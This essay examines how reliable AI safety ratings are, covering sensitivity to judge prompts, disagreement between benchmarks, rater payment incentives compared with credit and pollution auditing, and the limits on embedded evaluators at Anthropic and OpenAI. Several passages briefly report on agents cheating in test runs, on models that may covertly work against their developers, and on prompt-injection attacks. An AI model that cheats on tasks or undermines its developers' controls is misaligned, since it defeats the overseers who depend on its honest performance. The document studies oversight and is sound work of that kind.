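A rater that uses an AI judge has to choose the judge's instructions, and small changes in wording can change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge on answers from six models. The wording changed the share of answers judged harmful by up to 24 percentage points. Results for copyright were the most sensitive, while those for harassment did not change.

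The models' order changed much less. Six models form 15 pairs, and switching between two versions of the instructions changed the order of fewer than one pair on average. Wording is therefore a bigger problem for a label with a fixed pass mark than for a ranking. If the judge considers 20% of a model's answers harmful under one version, the model would pass a 25% limit, but it could fail under another version.

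The choice of judge can affect rankings more when many answers are hard to classify. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on answers from 16 small models. On the HarmBench test, the judges gave the same label to 75% of the answers and opposite labels to only 4%. In most of their disagreements, one judge labeled the answer ambiguous, meaning neither clearly harmful nor a clear refusal. GPT-4o gave that label to 55% of the answers and Llama to 47%.

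A rater must then decide how much credit to give an ambiguous answer. In the invented example below, that decision determines which model looks safer.

| Model | Safe | Ambiguous | Harmful | Score if ambiguous counts as harmful | Score if it counts as half | Score if it counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20 | 50 | 80 |

Across a range of such choices, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On a simpler test with few ambiguous answers, the gap was about one place with either judge. Shaik and colleagues studied very small models, which often produce muddled text. Larger models give fewer ambiguous answers, so their rankings should depend less on this choice.

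Giving the judge a precise definition of safety may not solve the problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe. Two raters with different definitions could therefore get similar results because they used the same judge. Three of the five tests that Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined used GPT-4o-mini.

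### Scope, measurement and weight

AI safety raters, like ESG raters, disagree because they differ in scope, measurement and weight. Nobody seems to have calculated how much each contributes, but the comparisons above give some idea.

AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta only 5%, but Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google. They attribute the difference to scope. They looked only at frameworks, and Meta's made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Other raters also counted safety research and reports on individual models. Scope probably also explains much of the disagreement between AgentHarm and AgentDojo, since AgentHarm tests whether a model obeys a malicious user and AgentDojo tests whether it resists an outside attacker.

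The five scoring methods produced rates from 12% to 97% for the same answers, so the choice of method alone can cause very large differences. Differences in method may also explain why the institute's reviewers gave Google's framework the same C+ as Anthropic's. SaferAI marks companies down for vague wording and found a lot of it in Google's framework. The institute's reviewers may have been more forgiving of vague wording or given more weight to the framework's strengths.

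Changing the weight given to each domain would hardly affect the order at the top of the July index. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google's. OpenAI would come first only for a reader who relied almost entirely on risk assessment, where it has a narrow lead that the letter grades do not show. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Meta ranks above the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but a buyer who cared mainly about current harms would rank it below them, because it has a D− in that domain and they each have a C−.

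The weight given to each measure also matters when models that do well on one tend to do badly on another. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A rater that counts only harmful answers will favour the most cautious models, while one that also penalises needless refusals may prefer others.

### Rating companies or models

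In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The gap between the two Google models is more than seven times the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a buyer who knew only that an agent ran on a Google model would know very little about how often it cheats.

Averaging the two models' cheating rates does not help much, because the simple average of 35% describes neither model. If customers gave 90% of their tasks to Flash, Google's agents would cheat in about 57% of tasks overall. That figure might interest a regulator, but it would mislead a customer choosing Neon.

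Many company ratings avoid the problem by looking mainly at one important model. Wan and colleagues scored each company on its flagship, and FAR.AI tested one model from each of four companies. This is reasonable for customers who use that model, but a company could earn a good rating with its flagship while also selling a much less safe model.

For misuse, a company's weakest model may matter most, because an attacker can choose which model to use. FAR.AI makes this argument about the whole industry, noting that someone refused by one model will probably try another. A company rating could therefore include the worst result among all the models the company currently offers, as well as the result for its flagship.

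Even a model's name may not be specific enough to identify what a rating covers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison included two altered models, versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with their refusals removed. A buyer could not rely on the original model's good score to judge such a version. This is a particular problem for developers that release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), since anyone can then modify the model.

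Company ratings remain useful for judging a company's security, its treatment of employees who raise concerns and its willingness to delay a release. These affect all its models, including future ones, and investors and job applicants have good reason to care about them. A customer choosing an agent needs a result for the exact model and version, and should expect that result to go out of date when the developer changes either.

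### Different tests for different dangers

Stelling and colleagues argue that ratings of different aspects of safety "complement rather than contradict each other". Wang and colleagues likewise expect tests of different behaviour to disagree, and do not think this disagreement makes any of them invalid. Similarly, a car can protect its passengers well in a crash and still be easy to steal, so crash tests and theft tests may rank cars differently.

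If this explains the disagreement, tests of the same danger should agree better than tests of different dangers, and some do. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models comply with harmful requests that use known tricks to get past their safeguards. Across 19 models, the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. The sample is small and the plausible range is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result is what one would expect from two tests of harmful compliance.

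Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied ten kinds of harm. For each one, they measured how closely results correlated between different tests, and how closely they correlated with results for other harms within the same test. For fraud, the correlations were 0.84 between tests and 0.81 within them, so the tests seem to measure something in common. For privacy, they were 0.29 and 0.69. A model's privacy result therefore reflects the rater's choice of test more than it predicts how the model would do on another privacy test. Only four of the ten harms had higher correlations between tests than within them, all by small margins.

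The two tests of prompt injection give an even clearer example. Every attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in AgentDojo, and none succeeded in InjecAgent. Both tests cover the same danger but use different attacks and settings, and a buyer would need to know which are closer to what an agent will face at work.

When tests measure different dangers, disagreement between them is a reason to publish their results separately. A hospital worried about hidden instructions in patients' emails gets little help from a grade that also reflects whether the model refuses to write malware. For each danger, the hospital would learn more from two tests with different scoring methods than from one test with more questions, because extra questions cannot correct a fault in the scoring.

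Buyers can trust a company's poor ratings more when very different methods produce them. xAI came last in four of the five columns in the table of companies: written promises, openness, practices as judged by a panel, and its model's resistance to attack. The table is much less useful for choosing between OpenAI and Google.

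## How payment and competition affect a rater's honesty

Raters can agree with one another because they are all lenient. A rater that depends on fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient, since a company that expects a bad result can hire another rater. People in finance call this arrangement issuer-pays, and the AI equivalent is developer-pays. Credit raters and factory auditors have long worked this way, so there is evidence on what keeps them honest.

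### What a rater gains and risks by inflating

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a rater that examines an investment, proposes a rating and collects its fee only if the issuer decides to publish. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating. A rater that finds a bad investment can therefore report honestly and earn nothing, or call the investment good and take the fee. If the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the rater from then on. The rater inflates if

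fee > chance of discovery × value of future business

The chance of discovery is the probability that the rater's finding that an investment is bad was correct, times the probability that a bad investment defaults. If the finding is right 90% of the time and one bad investment in nine defaults, the chance is 10%.

The invented figures below show what can lead a rater to inflate its ratings. The rater stays honest in the first row and inflates in all the others.

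| Situation | Gain from inflating | Chance of discovery | Value today of the business it would lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Failures are rare | 1 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Discovery takes ten years | 1 | 10% | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| Few clients come back | 1 | 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| One client brings much of the business | 3 | 10% | 20 | 2 |

In the third row, the rater values money a year from now at about 9% less than money today. In the last row, the rater would lose the client's other fees as well as this one if it gave an honest bad rating.

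Severe AI risks resemble the cases in the second and third rows. Suppose a rater passes an unsafe model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident. If only an incident could expose the rater, its future business would have to be worth more than 1,000 fees to keep it honest. A leak or another rater's test could expose it sooner, which is one reason to have several raters test the same model.

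A rater can also lose its reputation only once, so inflating many ratings can be profitable even when inflating one isn't. With the starting numbers, inflating one rating brings in 1 but has an expected loss of 2. Inflating 20 at the same time brings in 20, and the expected loss is only about 17.6 even if the investments fail independently. If they all fail together or not at all, as mortgage investments might in a housing crash, the expected loss stays at 2, so inflating three ratings is enough to make a profit.

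Bolton and colleagues expect raters to inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and fewer investments fail. They also show that a more accurate rater isn't necessarily more honest. Its good ratings are worth more, which raises the fee it can charge for a false one, but the investments it finds bad are more likely to default and expose it. In a related model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, a rater may build trust through accurate ratings and then exploit it by selling inflated ones.

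### Ratings shopping

Published ratings can be too high even if no rater lies, because the bank seeking a rating can choose which estimate investors see. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, quote Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that a bank that disliked a proposed rating could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". Choosing among raters for the most favourable result is called ratings shopping.

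Suppose a company's true safety score is 50, and each rater is equally likely to give it 40, 50 or 60, so the raters are right on average. The company asks three of them and publishes the highest score.

1. The three scores can come out in 27 equally likely combinations.
2. In 19 of them, at least one rater gives a 60. In seven, the highest score is 50. In only one do all three raters give a 40.
3. The average published score is therefore (19 × 60 + 7 × 50 + 1 × 40) / 27, or 56.7.

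| Raters asked | Chance of publishing a 60 | Average published score | Average if raters give 30, 50 or 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 56% | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 87% | 58.6 | 67.3 |

The last column shows that shopping inflates scores more when raters' estimates are noisier. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the credit-rating failures. Banks had been able to shop for ratings since the early 1970s without an obvious bias, so the payment system alone cannot explain the timing. Newer investments were more complex, which gave honest raters more room to disagree.

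If a reader knew that every company had asked three raters and published the best score, they could subtract 6.7 points from each published score. The typical error would then be 5.4 points, compared with 8.2 for a single score from one rater, because the best of three scores still contains information from all of them. But readers rarely know how many raters a company asked. If they subtract 6.7 points from every score, they also penalize companies that asked one rater and published the result, which gives those companies a good reason to start shopping for ratings.

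Shopping for a favorable rating would change little where raters nearly always agree, as they do on ordinary companies' credit. AI safety tests leave much more room for it because a model can rank differently on different tests. For example, xAI could truthfully advertise that Grok 4.20 did best on AgentDojo among the models compared, and leave out that it did worst on AgentHarm.

### How a second rater can make ratings less reliable

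Competition normally gives sellers a reason to improve their products. Competition among raters also lets the rated company switch to another rater. In an invented example of how this can leave readers worse off, half of all products are safe, each rater is honest and is right 80% of the time, and companies publish only good ratings.

With one rater, 80% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones get a good rating, so a product with a good rating is safe 80% of the time. With two raters, 96% of safe products and 36% of unsafe ones get at least one good rating, so a product that displays one is safe only 73% of the time (96/132). If companies had to publish both results, a product with two good ratings would be safe 94% of the time. The second rater adds information, but anyone who takes a published rating at face value is worse off than with one rater, because companies can choose which rating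 to publish.

A company with two good ratings would show both, so a careful reader would infer from a single good rating that the other was bad, and that the product is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors reason this way and others do not. They find that two honest raters produce less total benefit than one, because issuers have more chances to sell to trusting investors at high prices, and selling at those prices also drives careful investors out of the market.

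Their result compares markets in which raters are equally honest. Two honest raters are better than one that inflates its ratings. A monopoly can gain more by inflating, since an issuer values a first good rating more than a second, but it also has more future business to lose. When the researchers extended the model to two periods, so that a reputation's value depended on future fees, the same condition determined whether raters were honest in both kinds of market. Requiring every issuer to buy both ratings would work better than either market, because a rater's income would no longer depend on its verdict and issuers could not shop for a favorable rating.

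Becker and Milbourn, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, found that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as Fitch grew into a stronger competitor to Moody's and S&P. Other changes over the same period may explain the decline, but the finding fits the theory. It also shows the risk of relying on new entrants to keep AI raters honest, at least while developers choose which results to publish.

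### Credit ratings before 2008

Between 2002 and 2006, Moody's profits tripled as banks sold more structured products, securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main raters wrote in an e-mail that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The raters later downgraded large numbers of these products, including many rated AAA, the top grade.

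Comparisons across many ratings are better evidence than the e-mail, which records one analyst's opinion. In a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in subprime mortgage securities, so losing a single client could be expensive. He, Qian and Strahan found that raters treated large issuers of structured products more favourably. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, as the reputation model predicts.

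Griffin and Tang found that raters often adjusted their credit models' results, usually upwards, before settling on a rating. These adjustments could have reflected information that the models had missed. But in later work on one rater, they found that its surveillance team judged products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that assigned the ratings, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The rater evidently could have issued more accurate ratings than it did.

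*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises the study that isolates payment most directly, by Strobl and Xia. It looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Honest mistakes also contributed to inflated ratings. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that the company's historical data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate how bad things would get. Such mistakes would not by themselves make ratings more favorable to large clients, though large issuers may have had better products in ways the studies could not measure. Payment probably explains part of the inflation, but nobody has established how much.

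### ESG raters and their owners' clients

Most ESG raters sell their ratings to investors, which should protect them from pressure by the companies they rate. Two takeovers in 2019 tested that protection. Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM. After the takeovers, some companies the ESG raters assessed were also valuable customers of the raters' new owners, because they paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings.

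Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied more than 25,000 ESG ratings from before and after credit rating agencies took over ESG raters. The ESG ratings of the agencies' existing credit clients rose by about 17% of a standard deviation, based on the spread of three other raters' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with the credit rater. It was smaller for companies that published clearer ESG information or had more long-term institutional shareholders, perhaps because their investors would more easily notice a generous rating.

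The ratings appear to have become worse at predicting later ESG news. They should have become better if the raters had raised their clients' ratings because of favorable information they learned privately through credit rating. Both sides also gained from the higher ratings. The clients issued more green bonds (debt that funds environmental projects) and borrowed more cheaply, while Moody's and S&P kept more of their credit-rating business.

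Commercial ties do not always inflate ratings. Guo, Li and colleagues (*Navigating New Waters*, 2025) found no evidence that the accounting firm Deloitte inflated ESG ratings for its audit clients when it began rating companies in China. Its ratings of those clients predicted bad ESG news better than its ratings of other companies did, and better than other agencies' ratings. Knowledge gained through one service can therefore improve another. The net effect of a tie depends on whether this knowledge improves the ratings more than the commercial interest biases them, and a reader can find out only by checking the ratings against later events.

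### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on payment comes from a randomised trial by Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants told the researchers that they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

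The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. The system changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
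4. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000. The average stayed the same.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced checks at some of the plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

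The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in their waste water. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old system, and falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or power cut off. More honest reports changed behaviour because the regulator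 was ready to act on them, and a voluntary label has no such backing unless buyers act on it.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, even an honest auditor would have to do it less thoroughly.

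### Who should pay

When readers pay for ratings, the rated company loses its direct hold over the rater, but this creates a free-rider problem. Suppose a rating costs 50,000 to produce and is worth 100 to each of 1,000 buyers. Together they would gain twice what it costs, but each would prefer to let the others pay and hear the result from them. The rater can respond by showing its ratings only to subscribers, but then most of the public never sees them.

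Information also leaks through share prices, which move when informed investors trade. In the model in *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2025), the price reveals more as more investors subscribe to the rater's service, so each subscription is worth less. Once enough investors care about a company's emissions, the rater earns the most by limiting how many of them it informs.

Lovo and Olivier's model explains why some ESG raters charge companies and others charge investors. When most investors care about emissions, a published rating removes a risk that worries them, which raises the expected share price, so companies will pay for it. When few investors care, those few tend to bet against the company, and better information lets them do so more confidently. This lowers the expected price, so the rater has to charge investors instead. Companies with high expected emissions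 are the least willing to pay. By the same logic, if AI developers paid for their own ratings, coverage would have gaps where buyers most expect bad news. The model assumes that raters tell the truth, so it can't explain which raters inflate their ratings.

Raters paid by readers rather than by the companies they rate have biases too. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies tended to get higher ESG ratings from a rater that shared major shareholders with them. A company's rating also rose after a change in the rater's ownership created such a link. According to HKU Business School's *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, the data cover a short period and the researchers could not establish the cause, though the owners' influence and interests best fitted the results. Some readers may also want lenient ratings, because a fund manager whose rules allow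 only highly rated investments has more to choose from when raters are generous.

Payment by the rated company can also have an advantage, because the rating can then reflect its managers' effort. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) describes a company whose value depends partly on its managers' effort and partly on circumstances they cannot control. Investors can predict how hard managers will work, so they pay for news about the circumstances. Managers prefer a rating that also reflects their effort, because the rating affects the price at which they can sell their shares.

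Suppose an owner who plans to sell soon can spend 6 on improvements that make the company worth 10 more. If the rating ignores the improvements, the sale price stays the same and the owner loses 6. If the rating reflects them and the price rises by 8, the owner gains 2. The rating that is most informative to investors about the company's value can therefore give the owner the least incentive to improve it. This matters for safety labels because their advocates want to motivate developers as well as inform buyers. But the rater in this model does not lie for money, so the stronger incentive to improve is a reason to keep some link between developers and raters only if something else controls rating inflation.

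One way to control rating inflation is to make the fee independent of the rating. In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three main credit raters under which issuers would pay before they knew the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still suppress bad ones. The researchers would therefore also require raters to disclose every rating that an issuer pays for. Under both rules, however, a rater gets the same fee for careful work and for guesswork, so it has little reason to be careful.

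A central pool has the same weakness and also needs a source of funding. A compulsory levy on companies could fund it without giving them any influence over their own results, as long as they did not choose the rater or control the pool. In Gujarat, the engineers' checks and the accuracy bonus gave auditors a reason to do the work. The checks were possible because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain soon after the first. A second team could repeat an AI rater's tests in much the same way, which would catch careless or invented results but not a flaw in the test itself.

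## How independent AI safety evaluators are

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it, because it needs the developer's permission to see internal models and records and may need permission again to publish what it learns from them. Even without payment, an evaluator can misjudge a company if it campaigns against the company's plans or shares its outlook.

The Future of Life Institute works from public material and a voluntary survey, so no company can block its assessments or edit its findings. METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce have all agreed to work inside developers' offices, where they can learn much more but must accept the developer's conditions.

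### Who funds the evaluators

METR asks the public for donations. METR (2025) said in its November progress report that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. One was to partner with AI companies to regularly assess whether the industry is at serious near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

The companies also contribute in kind. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. This support is worth money to an organisation that uses models heavily, and a company could stop providing it.

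Transluce has a similar arrangement for a six-week pilot at OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These contributions give OpenAI less influence than a fee would, because Transluce cannot save them or spend them on other work.

Commercial evaluators have more to gain from a developer's goodwill. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying what happens inside models, is also working at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but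 an evaluator has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

Anthropic has published its own criteria, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A consulting firm can own no shares in a developer and still hope to win other business from it.

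*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose all their financial relationships, and for urgent work on payment models that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also wants AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public checks on audit quality. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, which could gain from a larger market for audits, so the paper's case for more auditing needs careful examination. Its proposals on independence are easier to trust because they would restrict those same organisations.

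Each alternative payer has a weakness. An insurer would want an accurate assessment of the harms it covers, but if its policy pays at most $100 million, it has no reason to distinguish a $100 million incident from a $10 billion one. A regulator has nothing to sell, but its budget may depend on politicians who want the industry to grow. An industry levy could be small. A levy of $1 million a year on each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would raise $9 million, almost enough for two of METR's lines of work. Large developers could easily afford this, so deciding who controls the money would be harder than raising it.

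### What evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The two companies have since implemented this very differently.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

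OpenAI announced four narrower projects in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; free to talk only to employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
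| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models; OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that evaluators need to talk to employees because employees can point out what the evaluators have missed.

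OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. But if such an employee approaches Apollo's team first, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. That would probably discourage an employee with a complaint about management.

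A host can also narrow an evaluation after it has started. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

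Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right about the agreement, but the scope matters. One claim Apollo set out to check is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use. Records from part of one model's training could not settle that claim. A report limited to those records might find nothing wrong, and a hurried reader could take it as reassurance about the whole company.

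Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff for the role and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR needs the companies' continued cooperation, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process, including by giving them the option to leave the exercise silently.

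The option to leave quietly may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it limits what readers can infer from the published results. If six companies joined an exercise and the two with the worst results left, the report would cover only the better four, and nobody outside would know that the others had taken part.

Even an evaluator with an employee's access relies partly on the company's honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

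### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded team publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. The team can say whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions.

METR needed that right in November, after Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

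Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it points to a lasting problem, because the evidence that best shows how fast a developer is advancing would often help its competitors most. A company could therefore apply a narrow confidentiality rule in good faith and still remove the parts of a report that readers most need.

OpenAI's terms allow redaction too, and the company can ask for publication to be delayed. With a three-month delay, a finding about a model may be published after customers have moved on to the next one, though the delay matters little for a finding about how a company is run.

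Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

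Readers can learn something from a refusal, but not very much if companies also refuse for innocent reasons. Suppose one in five of the statements Apollo wants to publish is seriously damaging, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of the damaging ones and, to protect confidentiality, 40% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 statements, it would refuse 16 damaging ones and 32 harmless ones. A refusal should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a statement is damaging from 20% to 33%.

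Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its evaluation as essential to the agreement. Without that right, readers could not tell which questions Apollo investigated and which it had no means of answering.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Even if Transluce explains the restriction, the public cannot see its results about the models where, if Apollo is right, some of the worst risks arise.

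Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them. The committee can act on the findings, but it is part of the organisation being assessed, and buyers will not see the full findings.

### What METR learned from private evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models at least three times in 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but criticized Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

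1. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.
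2. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
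3. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

If METR issued pass marks, Anthropic might have earned three. A buyer who saw only the marks would not have known that in October METR credited the models' limitations more than the company's safeguards. This matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next model, because a more capable model would not have the same limitations.

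The October review was fairly light. The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal report but lacked the access that METR's embedded team now has. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review is unflattering. But when a company can veto reviews, the public normally sees only the ones it allows.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Raters that work from public documents could not have known this. Even if companies' official reports are truthful, as the Future of Life Institute has to assume, they can leave out the worst examples.

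The two versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public version was false, but a rater who saw only that version would have been too confident that the speed-up was below two.

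Ratings based on public evidence are likely to be too generous because each company chooses what to publish about itself. The size of the error is unknown because the comparison has been made for only a few claims by one company. If public evidence inflates every developer's grade by about the same amount, the grades are too high but the ranking is still right.

METR has examined Anthropic's private evidence more closely than anyone seems to have examined that of Mistral or DeepSeek. If a rater lowered only Anthropic's grade for weak monitoring, it would penalise the company for letting evaluators in, and other developers would have a reason to keep them out. The rater could avoid this by assuming that other companies have similar undisclosed weaknesses until someone examines them.

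### Raters that are also advocates

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. It organised the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and one indicator in its index covers that statement.

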